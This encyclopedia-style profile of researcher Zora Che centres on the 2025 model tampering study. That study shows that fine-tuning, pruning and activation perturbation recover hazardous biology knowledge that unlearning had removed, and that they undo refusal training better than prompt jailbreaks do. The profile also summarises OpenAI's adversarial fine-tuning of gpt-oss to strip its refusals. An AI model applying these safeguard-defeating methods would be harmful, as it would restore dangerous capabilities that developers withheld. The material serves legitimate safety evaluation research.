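# Zora Che: career and research on testing what language models can do

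## Education, fellowships and research posts

Zora Che is a computer science researcher who entered the doctoral programme at the University of Maryland, College Park, after a degree at Boston University. Most of Che's papers concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and several are about how to find out what such a model can do. In the best known, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested models by altering their internals as well as their prompts. Che and Casper are joint first authors. The work has readers outside computer science because governments have begun to write tests of this kind into their rules for managing AI risk, and a test that relies on prompts alone can miss an ability the model still has.

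Most of the biography comes from two short accounts by Che: a profile in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, and an undated copy of Che's home page at an address that is not evidently Che's own. The copy probably dates from early 2025, because it describes Che as a Cooperative AI fellow, which the foundation announced on 15 January of that year, and still lists as workshop papers two studies that came out in full later in 2025.

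### Boston University and the first research

Che's home page lists a B.A. in mathematics and a B.A. in computer science from Boston University, both summa cum laude. The foundation's profile lists a single B.A. in both subjects, and neither source gives a year. Che's honours thesis was on multi-modal misinformation detection, which uses software to look for misleading material by analysing more than one medium together, such as a picture and its caption.

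Che also worked on anomaly detection for CMS, a large particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Anomaly detection means using a program to flag readings that differ from normal ones. In 2020 Che spoke at CERN's CMS Week on "AutoDQM and RPC Monitoring", in a segment on the part of the detector that registers muons, which are particles similar to electrons but heavier.

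Che's third undergraduate research project was on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally. Che did it as an NSF-REU scholar, under a US National Science Foundation scheme that pays undergraduates to join a research group. The earliest item in dblp's *Zora Che*, a page in an online computer science bibliography, is a 2022 fairness paper published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Che was the second of four authors, with Bang An, Mucong Ding and Furong Huang. The University of Maryland's *Department Phonebook* lists An and Ding as doctoral students and Huang as an assistant professor, so Che's connection with Maryland probably goes back at least to 2022. The NSF placement may have been at Maryland and may have led to this paper, but nothing on Che's home page connects the placement with the paper.

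Che credits the Goldwater Scholarship and the New York Times College Scholarship with supporting Che's work. The Goldwater goes to American undergraduates who plan research careers in science, mathematics or engineering. Outside research, Che has shown art at Gray Area in San Francisco and Chashama Open Studios in New York. Che also worked for Impact Labs, a nonprofit that helps students get into technology work with a social purpose, and led the planning of its 2023 summit.

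### The doctorate and the question of the adviser

Che's accounts give no starting year for the doctorate. The dblp database lists nothing by Che for 2023, four preprints for 2024 and six for 2025 up to 22 November. Of the eleven papers, including the fairness paper, Che is first author of one, the tampering study, and second author of five. One of those five, on watermarking language model output, won a best paper award at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, according to Che's home page. Its first author is Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess.

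Huang seems most likely to be Che's adviser, but this is unconfirmed. Huang co-authored nine of the eleven preprints and is listed last on seven of them, the position machine learning papers usually give to the senior researcher. The other two preprints are the ones Che wrote with Scale AI. This is good circumstantial evidence, but a student can publish for years with a professor who is not the formal adviser. Che does not name an adviser in the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, though most of the other doctoral students do, and the Maryland directory does not list advisers.

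### MATS and the project on what models know about themselves

Two of Che's research projects were part of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). MATS is an independent programme that matches new researchers with mentors in AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), governance and security. Each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected scholars can continue for six to twelve months in London.

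The tampering study, by Che, Casper and colleagues, is one of the two. The programme's page on the paper lists Che as the MATS fellow behind it, and the paper acknowledges research support from MATS. Casper, then at MIT, also listed MATS as an affiliation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's staff profile, *Stephen Casper*, Casper is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and leads a research stream at MATS. Casper may have been Che's mentor there, but neither the paper nor the programme's page describes their relationship.

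Max Kleiman-Weiner mentored Che's other MATS project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, from July 2025, records a grant of $34,147 for 2024–25 that covered Che and another scholar, Jinyeop Song. Song worked on measuring how much power a language model agent has over its surroundings. Che's project aimed to make information from several language models more reliable. It looked at what the foundation calls their "metacognitive calibration", or how accurately a model can judge its own knowledge and confidence and how well it can predict what others know.

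*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines calibration as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, such as whether 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every confidence level p. The work distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

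A hypothetical case shows the connection with groups of models. Three models answer a question. Two give the same wrong answer with low confidence, and the third gives the right answer with high confidence. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, while a vote weighted by confidence can pick the right one if confidence reflects accuracy. If the two weaker models also report high confidence, the weighting doesn't help. Predicting what another model can answer correctly could also be useful, since a model might then pass the question on or give less weight to another model's unjustified confidence.

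How well language models assess themselves was an open question when Che took it up, and it still is. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models' scores for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated, and that a model could be trained to predict whether it would know an answer before it saw the options. Later results are less encouraging. Post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, perhaps because the reward models in such training favour confident replies. Models that have to state their confidence in words mostly overstate it. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, adds that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its self-assessment less accurate. It also describes two remedies that helped in experiments: a system prompt that tells the model it is good at judging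 itself, and reinforcement learning that rewards accurate self-assessment as well as good answers.

These findings are about models judging themselves, and any that Che made about models judging one another are not public. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that both scholars were continuing in the MATS extension phase and aimed to publish papers. As of November 2025, dblp lists no paper by Che on models judging one another, though a later one may exist. The listed paper with the closest title, a 2025 preprint on "self-reflective defense", is about security.

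### The Cooperative AI fellowship and Scale AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which had paid for the MATS project, also chose Che for its first cohort of PhD fellows. The foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate and on the risks that arise when many of them interact. It chose sixteen fellows from 177 applications. Staff and outside experts assessed the candidates in two stages, considering the likely impact of their proposals, their academic record and their interest in problems involving several AI systems. The announcement does not describe Che's proposal or the size of the award.

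Later in 2025 Che published two papers with Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. The first presents TutorBench, a test of language models as tutors. Che is second of its fourteen authors, and Scale Labs' *Papers*, the company's research list, dates it to 11 September 2025. The other, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), examines whether models of genetic sequences can regain knowledge that their developers had kept out of the training data. Che and Boyi Wei contributed equally to it. The author line lists Che's affiliations as Scale AI and the University of Maryland, with the note "Work done while at Scale AI".

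That note is the only evidence about the post itself. Che had probably left Scale AI by the time the paper came out in autumn 2025, because Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a co-author who was still publishing from there in January 2026, has no such note. The job may not have been an internship. On other papers listed by Scale Labs, some authors have the note "Work done during internship at Scale AI", whereas Che shares the vaguer wording with Summer Yue, whom other papers there mark as a senior author. This is weak evidence, since authors word these notes as they like. Che's title and dates at Scale AI remain unconfirmed.

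Che's role in late 2026 is unclear. The last dated evidence is the author line of the paper on genetic-sequence models, from autumn 2025, which lists Che at the University of Maryland. The university's undated directory lists Che as a "PhD Candidate". It seems to use that title for doctoral students generally, so the listing doesn't show whether Che had only the dissertation left, as it would at many universities.

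### Stated aims and the Kernel essay

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship profile, Che describes the goal as AI that is in keeping with human values and strengthens "human agency in complex settings", and lists earlier work on language models' robustness against attack, watermarking and fairness. Che's home page describes the research more broadly, as work on the safety of large models, technical governance and fairness, all aimed at how best to align technology. The published work fits the home page's description better, because human agency is harder to find in it. Much of it is about finding weaknesses in models or in the methods meant to protect them. A 2024 preprint on regulating AI through auctions, with Che as second author, belongs to governance, and another from that year is about whether an ensemble of language models can yield a stronger one.

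But it is close to the subject of an essay Che wrote for *Kernel*, the magazine of the technology community Reboot. Reboot announced the luck-themed issue in *WE'RE FEELING LUCKY* (2024), which lists Che among the contributors. The essay is titled "Oracle in the Machine" on Che's home page and "Oracles in the Machine" in The Living Library, an online digest that reprints a long passage from it.

In *Oracles in the Machine*, Che draws on the sociologist Charles Cooley's idea that people come to understand themselves through how others see them. Online, some of that seeing is done by models, which infer a version of the user from small signs, such as a finger lingering on the screen. They respond to that version and so reinforce it, and users learn about themselves from a feedback loop whose workings they can't see. Che adds that the loop's aim is closer to keeping people on the product than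 to meeting their deepest needs, and doubts that those needs were ever a mathematical question.

Che's comparison of algorithms with oracles follows from this. Both seem to reveal what people cannot see for themselves, but Che attributes the opacity of divination to the limits of human knowledge, and that of algorithms partly to their complexity and partly to the institutions around them. Che draws on Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the difficulty of explaining machine learning at scale. Che thinks consumers run into the first and the last, because platforms hide their models and even an open account might not explain what a model is optimising for. The passage gives examples, such as the terse daily messages of the astrology app Co-Star, but no measurements. Che argues from the position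 of a user who sees only the output, while the tampering study, a year later, takes the position of a tester with access to the model's internals.

### Five terms

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model on which Che and colleagues based their experiments, has about eight billion of them. A prompt enters the model as lists of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In much simplified form, each layer computes h = f(Wx), where x is the previous layer's output, W is the layer's weights and f is a fixed function. The results h are *latent activations*, the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. In ordinary use, each prompt produces different latent activations from the same weights.

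*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, a program measures the model's error L on a batch of examples, calculates how L would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient, ∇L), and shifts the weights W to reduce the error. The update is W ← W − η∇L, where η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this with more fine-tuning. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which as few as ten examples could break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

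OpenAI kept GPT-3.5's weights, so outsiders could fine-tune the model only through a service the company controlled. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and change, and its developer can't control what people do with their copies. The developer of a closed model could lose control in the same way if someone stole or leaked its weights.

*Capability elicitation* means trying to make a model show an ability that it has but does not readily display. It is needed because a model that fails a set of biology questions may lack the knowledge or may have learned in training not to use it, and the score can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester can search for a better prompt, disturb the latent activations or fine-tune the model briefly. Success shows that the ability was within reach, but failure is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because another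 method might have worked. The best result from any set of attempts is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

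## The 2025 tampering study: can removed knowledge be brought back?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model before they release it. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. In the tampering study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against eleven kinds of attack to find out whether the knowledge was really gone. They also wanted to change how people test models for dangerous abilities in general.

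### The case against testing by prompt alone

Most testers look for dangerous behaviour with *input-space attacks*, which try to elicit it by changing only the text given to the model. Che and colleagues argue that these attacks give only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, because no tester can try every prompt. Llama 3 reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so there are roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of only 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the known universe.

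Prompt tests also leave out attacks that change the model itself, which a realistic test of an open-weight model has to include. Che and colleagues point out that Meta described no such attacks in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release. They propose adding *model tampering attacks*, which are attempts to elicit unwanted behaviour by changing the model's weights or latent activations.

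Their third argument is an analogy with safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times the load they expect, and testers should likewise put a model under more stress than its users will. The analogy is loose, because extra load on a floor is more of the same stress, while changing a model's weights is a different kind of stress from sending it a prompt, so a model could in principle fail one test and pass the other.

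The study addresses two questions. The first is how vulnerable models are to tampering, which is itself a threat to open-weight models, closed models that customers can fine-tune, and models whose weights leak. The second is whether testers can use tampering to anticipate the risk from prompts that nobody has thought of yet. That would make tampering useful for testing closed models too, but answering this question requires comparing attacks with one another across many models. The unlearning benchmark answers the first question.

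### Eight unlearning methods

Che and colleagues started every unlearning experiment from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning was meant to remove the knowledge that lets the model do well on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. The original model scores 0.70, while guessing among the four options scores about 0.25.

For each of eight methods, Che and colleagues trained the model on 1,600 passages of hazardous biology that it should forget and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia that it should keep. They saved a copy at eight evenly spaced points in each training run and publicly released all 64 copies. They also tested a 65th model, which the inventors of one of the methods had already published.

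Two of the methods mainly target the model's output. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the model's error on the hazardous passages while keeping it low on the rest. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the hazardous subject as a model without that knowledge would.

Five others act on the latent activations. Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations for hazardous text and preserves those for harmless text. RMU+LAT does the same while an adversary perturbs the activations during training, which should make the result more robust. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random noise, and representation rerouting (RR) turns them in a direction unrelated to the original. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) looks for projections of the activations that do the most damage on hazardous material and the least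 elsewhere.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is the only one of the eight methods that trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker. At every training step, the attacker fine-tunes the model for a few steps to bring the knowledge back, and the training then adjusts the model to withstand the attack.

### Eleven attacks

Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Two use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that raises the score. A third searches using the probability the model assigns to the text. In the fourth, another language model proposes and revises the wording, and in the fifth, the researchers wrote the prompt by hand.

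The other six are tampering attacks, which directly change the activations h or the weights W in the simplified layer h = f(Wx). One attack perturbs the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, and another perturbs the activations of a later layer. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. The remaining three are forms of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps W fixed and trains only a small correction to it, so the layer computes f((W + BA)x), where B and A are much smaller than W. The last attack applies LoRA using Wikipedia text, which the study calls benign because it has no particular connection with biology.

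Che and colleagues made every attack universal, meaning that one prompt or one alteration had to work for all the questions. An attack tailored to a single question could raise the score by making the model output the right letter, whether or not the model contained the relevant knowledge. For attacks other than fine-tuning, they used 64 held-out questions, about 5% of the test.

### How the study scores unlearning

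A model that answers everything at random has "forgotten" its biology, but nobody would want it. Che and colleagues therefore score a method by how much further the hazardous knowledge falls than general ability does:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in utility) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − chance)

Utility is a weighted average of three general tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half because it requires long answers and is the only one of the three that measures fluency. The denominator is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, the most that accuracy on WMDP-Bio can fall before the model is only guessing. A score of 1 means the model guesses on hazardous biology and has lost no utility, and the original model scores 0 by definition.

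Representation rerouting does best. It lowers WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Utility drops by only 0.01, from 0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2 = 0.6525 for the original model to 0.61/4 + 0.44/4 + 0.76/2 = 0.6425 for the rerouted model. The score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or about 0.96.

TAR shows why the score subtracts lost utility. It lowers WMDP-Bio almost as far, to 0.28, but MT-Bench falls from 0.78 to 0.12, close to the lowest possible score of 0.1. Utility drops by 0.38, so the score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09. The model still gets 0.54 on MMLU, so a tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage.

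The formula measures how well a method works when nobody is trying to defeat it, so a method with no robustness to attacks can still score high.

### What came back

For each method, the table gives the WMDP-Bio scores of the copy with the highest unlearning score, before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
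|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Rerouting looks close to perfect when tested with prompts. The best of five attacks raises its score from 0.26 to 0.28, barely above guessing. Tampering raises it to 0.66, about nine tenths of the way back to the original model's score. Tampering also fully restores the removed knowledge in ELM, which has nearly as good an unlearning score.

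Prompt attacks are also a poor guide to which methods best resist tampering. The best prompt recovers more knowledge from RMU than from rerouting (0.34 against 0.28), but the best tampering attack recovers less (0.57 against 0.66). In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested the same eight methods with prompts alone and judged RMU's removal of knowledge robust. That conclusion is hard to defend when a tampered RMU model reaches 0.57.

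TAR is the exception, with a score of 0.36 after the best tampering attack. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its score by more than 10 points. (The table lists a rise of 8 points, perhaps because some fine-tuning results were averaged across data sets.) Che and colleagues call this resistance unremarkable because the model had lost so much general ability.

That is fair as a practical judgement, because nobody would deploy a model that struggles to write fluently. But the damage can't fully explain the resistance to tampering. GradDiff damaged its model just as badly, leaving it with 0.13 on MT-Bench, and tampering still raised that model's score on the removed knowledge from 0.25 to 0.67. So training against a simulated attacker may have provided some real resistance, though it damaged the model too much to be useful here.

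It is harder to say how far TAR's resistance extends, because the simulated attacker in this study took 16 steps at a time and most of the actual attacks were no longer than that. *TamperBench* (2026), a project for testing such defences systematically, reports that researchers use different attacks, threat models and measures, which makes results for different defences hard to compare.

### How much training it took

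In the shortest run, the researchers fine-tuned the model for one step on a batch of 64 passages. Scores on WMDP-Bio rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. In a talk on the study, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) credits this finding to Che and calls Che the paper's lead.

The broader headline claim is that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, but the paper is inconsistent about this limit. Che and colleagues write in the main text that all the fine-tuning experiments used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The appendix table for the unlearning experiments lists nine runs, and four of them are longer. Those four used 400 examples each, three with 50 steps and one with 25. The 25 looks like a mistake, because two passes through 400 examples in batches of 16 would take 50 steps.

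The longer runs may come from an earlier version of the paper, which Che, Casper and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* claimed only that unlearning could be undone "within 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning". Perhaps they added shorter runs for the journal version, kept the old ones in the results and rewrote the claim to match the new ones. This is a guess, as the journal version does not explain the mismatch.

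The other five runs fit the claim. Each used 64 examples and between 1 and 16 steps. They include the single-step run, so the paper's most striking result doesn't depend on the longer runs. The "best tampering" scores in the results table are weaker evidence about 16 steps, because the table doesn't identify the run behind each score. Rerouting's 0.66, for example, could come wholly or partly from a 50-step run. The difference between 16 and 50 steps hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because even 50 steps used only 400 passages, far fewer than the 1,600 hazardous passages used to unlearn the material.

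### Suppressed or erased?

If unlearning had erased the knowledge from the weights, an attacker would have to teach it again from material that contained it. But the weights would still encode knowledge that had only been suppressed, and a small change to them in almost any sensible direction might bring it back. Casper describes safety training in general as suppression, in which a model absorbs harmful information from the internet during its first training and later training puts a "smiley face" on top.

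The single-step run is the best evidence for suppression, because its 64 passages came from the non-hazardous biology set. One update on harmless biology is unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, but it could plausibly disturb a mechanism that was blocking them. The way some of the methods work also suggests suppression. For RMU, the researchers retrained only layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model, so the weights in the other layers, and any knowledge stored in them, were unchanged.

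Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to reading every recovered point as knowledge that was there all along. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they argue that the testing itself can teach the model. Two of the paper's authors, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, also worked on the tampering study. The team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the question set they used was written, on multiple-choice questions about some of the set's fictitious authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other fictitious authors, whom it could not have known, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

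Prompts can also supply answers. In an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues, an optimised 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits (100 tokens at roughly 15 bits each), while encoding the right option for 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix could therefore, in principle, have contained the answers. To check, they overtrained a small Llama model on the test, optimised a prefix against the overtrained model and gave that prefix to the ordinary version, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

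This objection applies most strongly to Che and colleagues' runs with passages from the hazardous set, which may contain some of the tested material, and much less to their runs with harmless biology. Feng and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on material the model was supposed to keep, because recovery is then stronger evidence that the unlearning failed. Their example, also from Łucki and colleagues, is an RMU model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after training on five such samples.

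Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues scored fine-tuned models by which answer letter had the highest probability, accuracy on WMDP-Bio tended to return to its original level. It tended not to when they used the probability of each answer's full text, particularly for models unlearned with a method outside the eight in the tampering study. A recovered multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model can pick the right answer again, but not how well it could explain the subject to someone who wanted to use the knowledge.

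A cleaner test would apply the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the hazardous material. If that model stayed near 0.25 while the unlearned ones rose to 0.65, the difference would have to come from knowledge that unlearning had left behind. The study had no such model, because all 65 of its models descend from a Llama model that had already learned the material. The nearest thing to a control is the original model, whose score rose only from 0.70 to 0.71 under fine-tuning and the other tampering attacks. The attacks evidently add little to a model that already has the knowledge, but they might add more to one that lacks it.

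## The 2025 tampering study: does it predict attacks by prompt?

If a company keeps its model's weights secret and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can attack the model only through prompts. Its testers then need to know whether a prompt they haven't tried would get past the safeguards. To study this, Che and colleagues used *held-out attacks*, which play no part in a model's training or in a predictor's data and so can stand in for attacks nobody foresaw. The study's five prompt attacks all counted as held out because none of the eight unlearning methods trained a model against them.

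Tampering could help a tester in two ways. Its success might *correlate* with that of prompt attacks, so that models weak to one are weak to the other. Or it might give a *conservative estimate*, recovering at least as much capability as the best prompt attack does. An attack can do either without the other. Suppose prompts raise three models' scores by 2, 8 and 14 points. A tampering attack that raises them by 1, 4 and 7 points correlates perfectly but underestimates the danger for all three. One that raises each score by 40 points is a safe overestimate, but it can't show which model is weakest to prompts.

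In the study, the success of pruning, benign fine-tuning and perturbing the activations correlated with the success of prompt attacks. A different attack, fine-tuning on biology text, gave a conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks would succeed.

### What the eleven attacks have in common

Che and colleagues first looked for a pattern across all the attacks. They made a table with a row for each of the 65 unlearned models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Each cell held the number of points that attack added to that model's WMDP-Bio score. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, so that badly damaged models counted for little. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns that best reproduce the differences between rows.

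Three components explain 89% of the variation, so three well-chosen numbers about a model could reconstruct most of how its eleven results differ from other models'. If the attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain only 3/11, or 27%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems for Che and colleagues' view that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. They don't mention putting the attacks on a common scale, and without it the attacks with the largest and most variable effects dominate the total variance. Those are the fine-tuning attacks, and the first component mainly separates adversarial fine-tuning from everything else. The models are also closely related. If the copies from each unlearning method behaved identically, the table would have only eight distinct rows, and seven components would explain all the variance.

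The correlations between individual attacks are more informative. Prompt attacks correlate strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks correlate less with prompt attacks and with each other. Pruning and benign fine-tuning behave much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. In the appendix, Che and colleagues infer from the weaker correlations that tampering works through different mechanisms, which fits poorly with their reading of the components. Different mechanisms would also make tampering more useful, because an attack that duplicated the prompt results would add no information.

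### Fine-tuning against the best prompt

For the conservative estimate, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model (one LoRA and one full) with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

Tampering often recovered far more knowledge than prompts did, so it gives a safe but imprecise estimate of what prompts can recover. For example, tampering restored most or all of the removed knowledge in models treated with either rerouting or ELM, but prompts recovered 14 points with ELM and 2 with rerouting.

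Fine-tuning also took much less computation. A forward pass is one run of a model on its input, and a backward pass calculates the gradients. According to the paper, GCG, the best-known gradient-guided prompt search, took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes, while fine-tuning took 1 to 16 of each. Because the passes differ in length, these counts are only a rough guide to the computation required.

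The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided a private prompt attack as a stricter check. Only co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so the others couldn't have fitted their methods to it. Fine-tuning was at least as successful as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the private attack's success, but less strongly than before.

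Sixty out of 65 is still a strong result, but this single attack beat fine-tuning on five models, while the best of the five public attacks beat it on only one. The pattern was weaker for this less familiar attack, which is the kind it is supposed to help with.

### Does tampering add anything to prompt tests?

Che and colleagues tested whether a tester who has already tried several prompts learns anything new from tampering. They used linear regression to predict each model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under a few chosen attacks. There were six prompt attacks, including the institute's. They fitted each regression without the models from one unlearning method and then tested it on those models, since a tester might also face a model trained in an unknown way. For the main comparison, they also left one prompt attack at a time out of the inputs.

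With four attacks as inputs, adding tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83. In the appendix, the gain in R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, is 0.05 to 0.1. The two results roughly agree, since squaring the correlations gives 0.59 and 0.69, a gain of 0.10.

Part of this gain may come from how Che and colleagues made the comparison. They compared the best set of prompt attacks with the best set drawn from all the attacks. The second group contains every set in the first, so its best score can't be lower. With one prompt attack held out, there are 5 ways to choose four of the remaining five. Adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330, and the best of 330 sets will usually beat the best of 5 even if the additions are partly noise. The paper also reports that the five most accurate sets of three attacks each include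 some tampering, but this is weak evidence too, because 200 of the 220 possible sets of three do.

Che and colleagues think the true benefit is probably larger than they measured. The two strongest prompt attacks have a correlation of 0.88, so when one is held out, the other is a good substitute. A new attack might have no similar attack to stand in for it. This is plausible, but a new attack might also be less like tampering, as the weaker correlations with the institute's attack suggest, and the benefit could then be smaller.

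Tampering didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack. Prompt attacks resemble one another so closely that they already predict each other well.

### Models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks, attacks that make a model comply with requests it has been trained to refuse. They used nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version that complied with anything. An automatic grader scored the answers for compliance.

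All the refusal-trained models were vulnerable to tampering. Fine-tuning outperformed the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, but there was no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear correlation to having only nine models. Three components again explain most of the variation, this time 96%, but nine models can produce at most eight components.

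The one exception was the uncensored model. The original Llama model in the unlearning experiments was similar, in that the best prompt raised its score more than the best tampering attack did. (It isn't one of the 65 unlearned models, so the count of 64 doesn't include it.) Neither model had anything suppressed in the relevant area. Fine-tuning may beat prompts mainly because it undoes suppression. If so, a tester shouldn't expect it to give an upper limit on what prompts can elicit from a model with nothing suppressed.

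The comparison with Cascade is a bigger problem for the conservative estimate. Cascade is a private attack from Haize Labs, a company that stress-tests AI models, and it uses several exchanges with a model instead of one. In the main text, Che and colleagues report that tampering correlates well with Cascade, although this rests on the same nine models they found too few for the other prompt attacks. In the appendix, they add that tampering did not generally outperform Cascade, so the conservative estimate failed against what they considered a state-of-the-art prompt attack. The comparison was uneven because they questioned the tampered models in a single exchange. Questioning a fine-tuned model over several exchanges would be a fairer test.

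### How far the result reaches

Every model in both sets of experiments descends from one model with eight billion parameters. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently, but say that working with one let them study it in more depth. They also note that their data points are not independent, so they use p-values only to describe the shape of the data, not as formal tests. The count of 64 out of 65 calls for the same caution, because eight copies saved during one training run are closer to one observation than to eight. This is less of a problem for the regressions because they hold out whole unlearning methods.

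The result also depends on the task. The UK institute has its own test of biological abilities that could be misused, and the 65 models' scores on it correlated with their WMDP-Bio scores at r = 0.64. Che and colleagues subtracted the part of each score on the institute's test that WMDP-Bio predicted, then checked whether tampering could explain the remainder. It mostly could not, though pruning and benign fine-tuning did better than the other methods. The researchers concluded that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

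Even a perfect record on 65 models would not guarantee that tampering sets an upper bound on how well prompt attacks work, because no one has proved that a prompt can't do better. Che and colleagues call the pattern empirical and note that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms.

In an April 2025 talk on the study, Casper goes further and argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) for closed models. Casper reasons that fine-tuning brings out a harmful ability at least as well as any other known method, even when the ability is hidden behind a secret trigger. If brief fine-tuning can't make a model dangerous, a prompt probably can't either. For open-weight models, Casper claims only that such resistance could support a case that the model is probably no worse than existing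 alternatives.

Cascade is a small counterexample to the premise as stated. Casper says in the same talk that the best models resist only dozens of fine-tuning examples, so in practice almost any capable model would fail the test, including one whose defences against prompts are good enough for its use. For now, a tester can use the method to find hidden abilities and compare safeguards, but could rarely use it to clear a model for release.

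### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss with a much heavier form of fine-tuning before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

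The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory protocols, using data sets that included the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking exercises.

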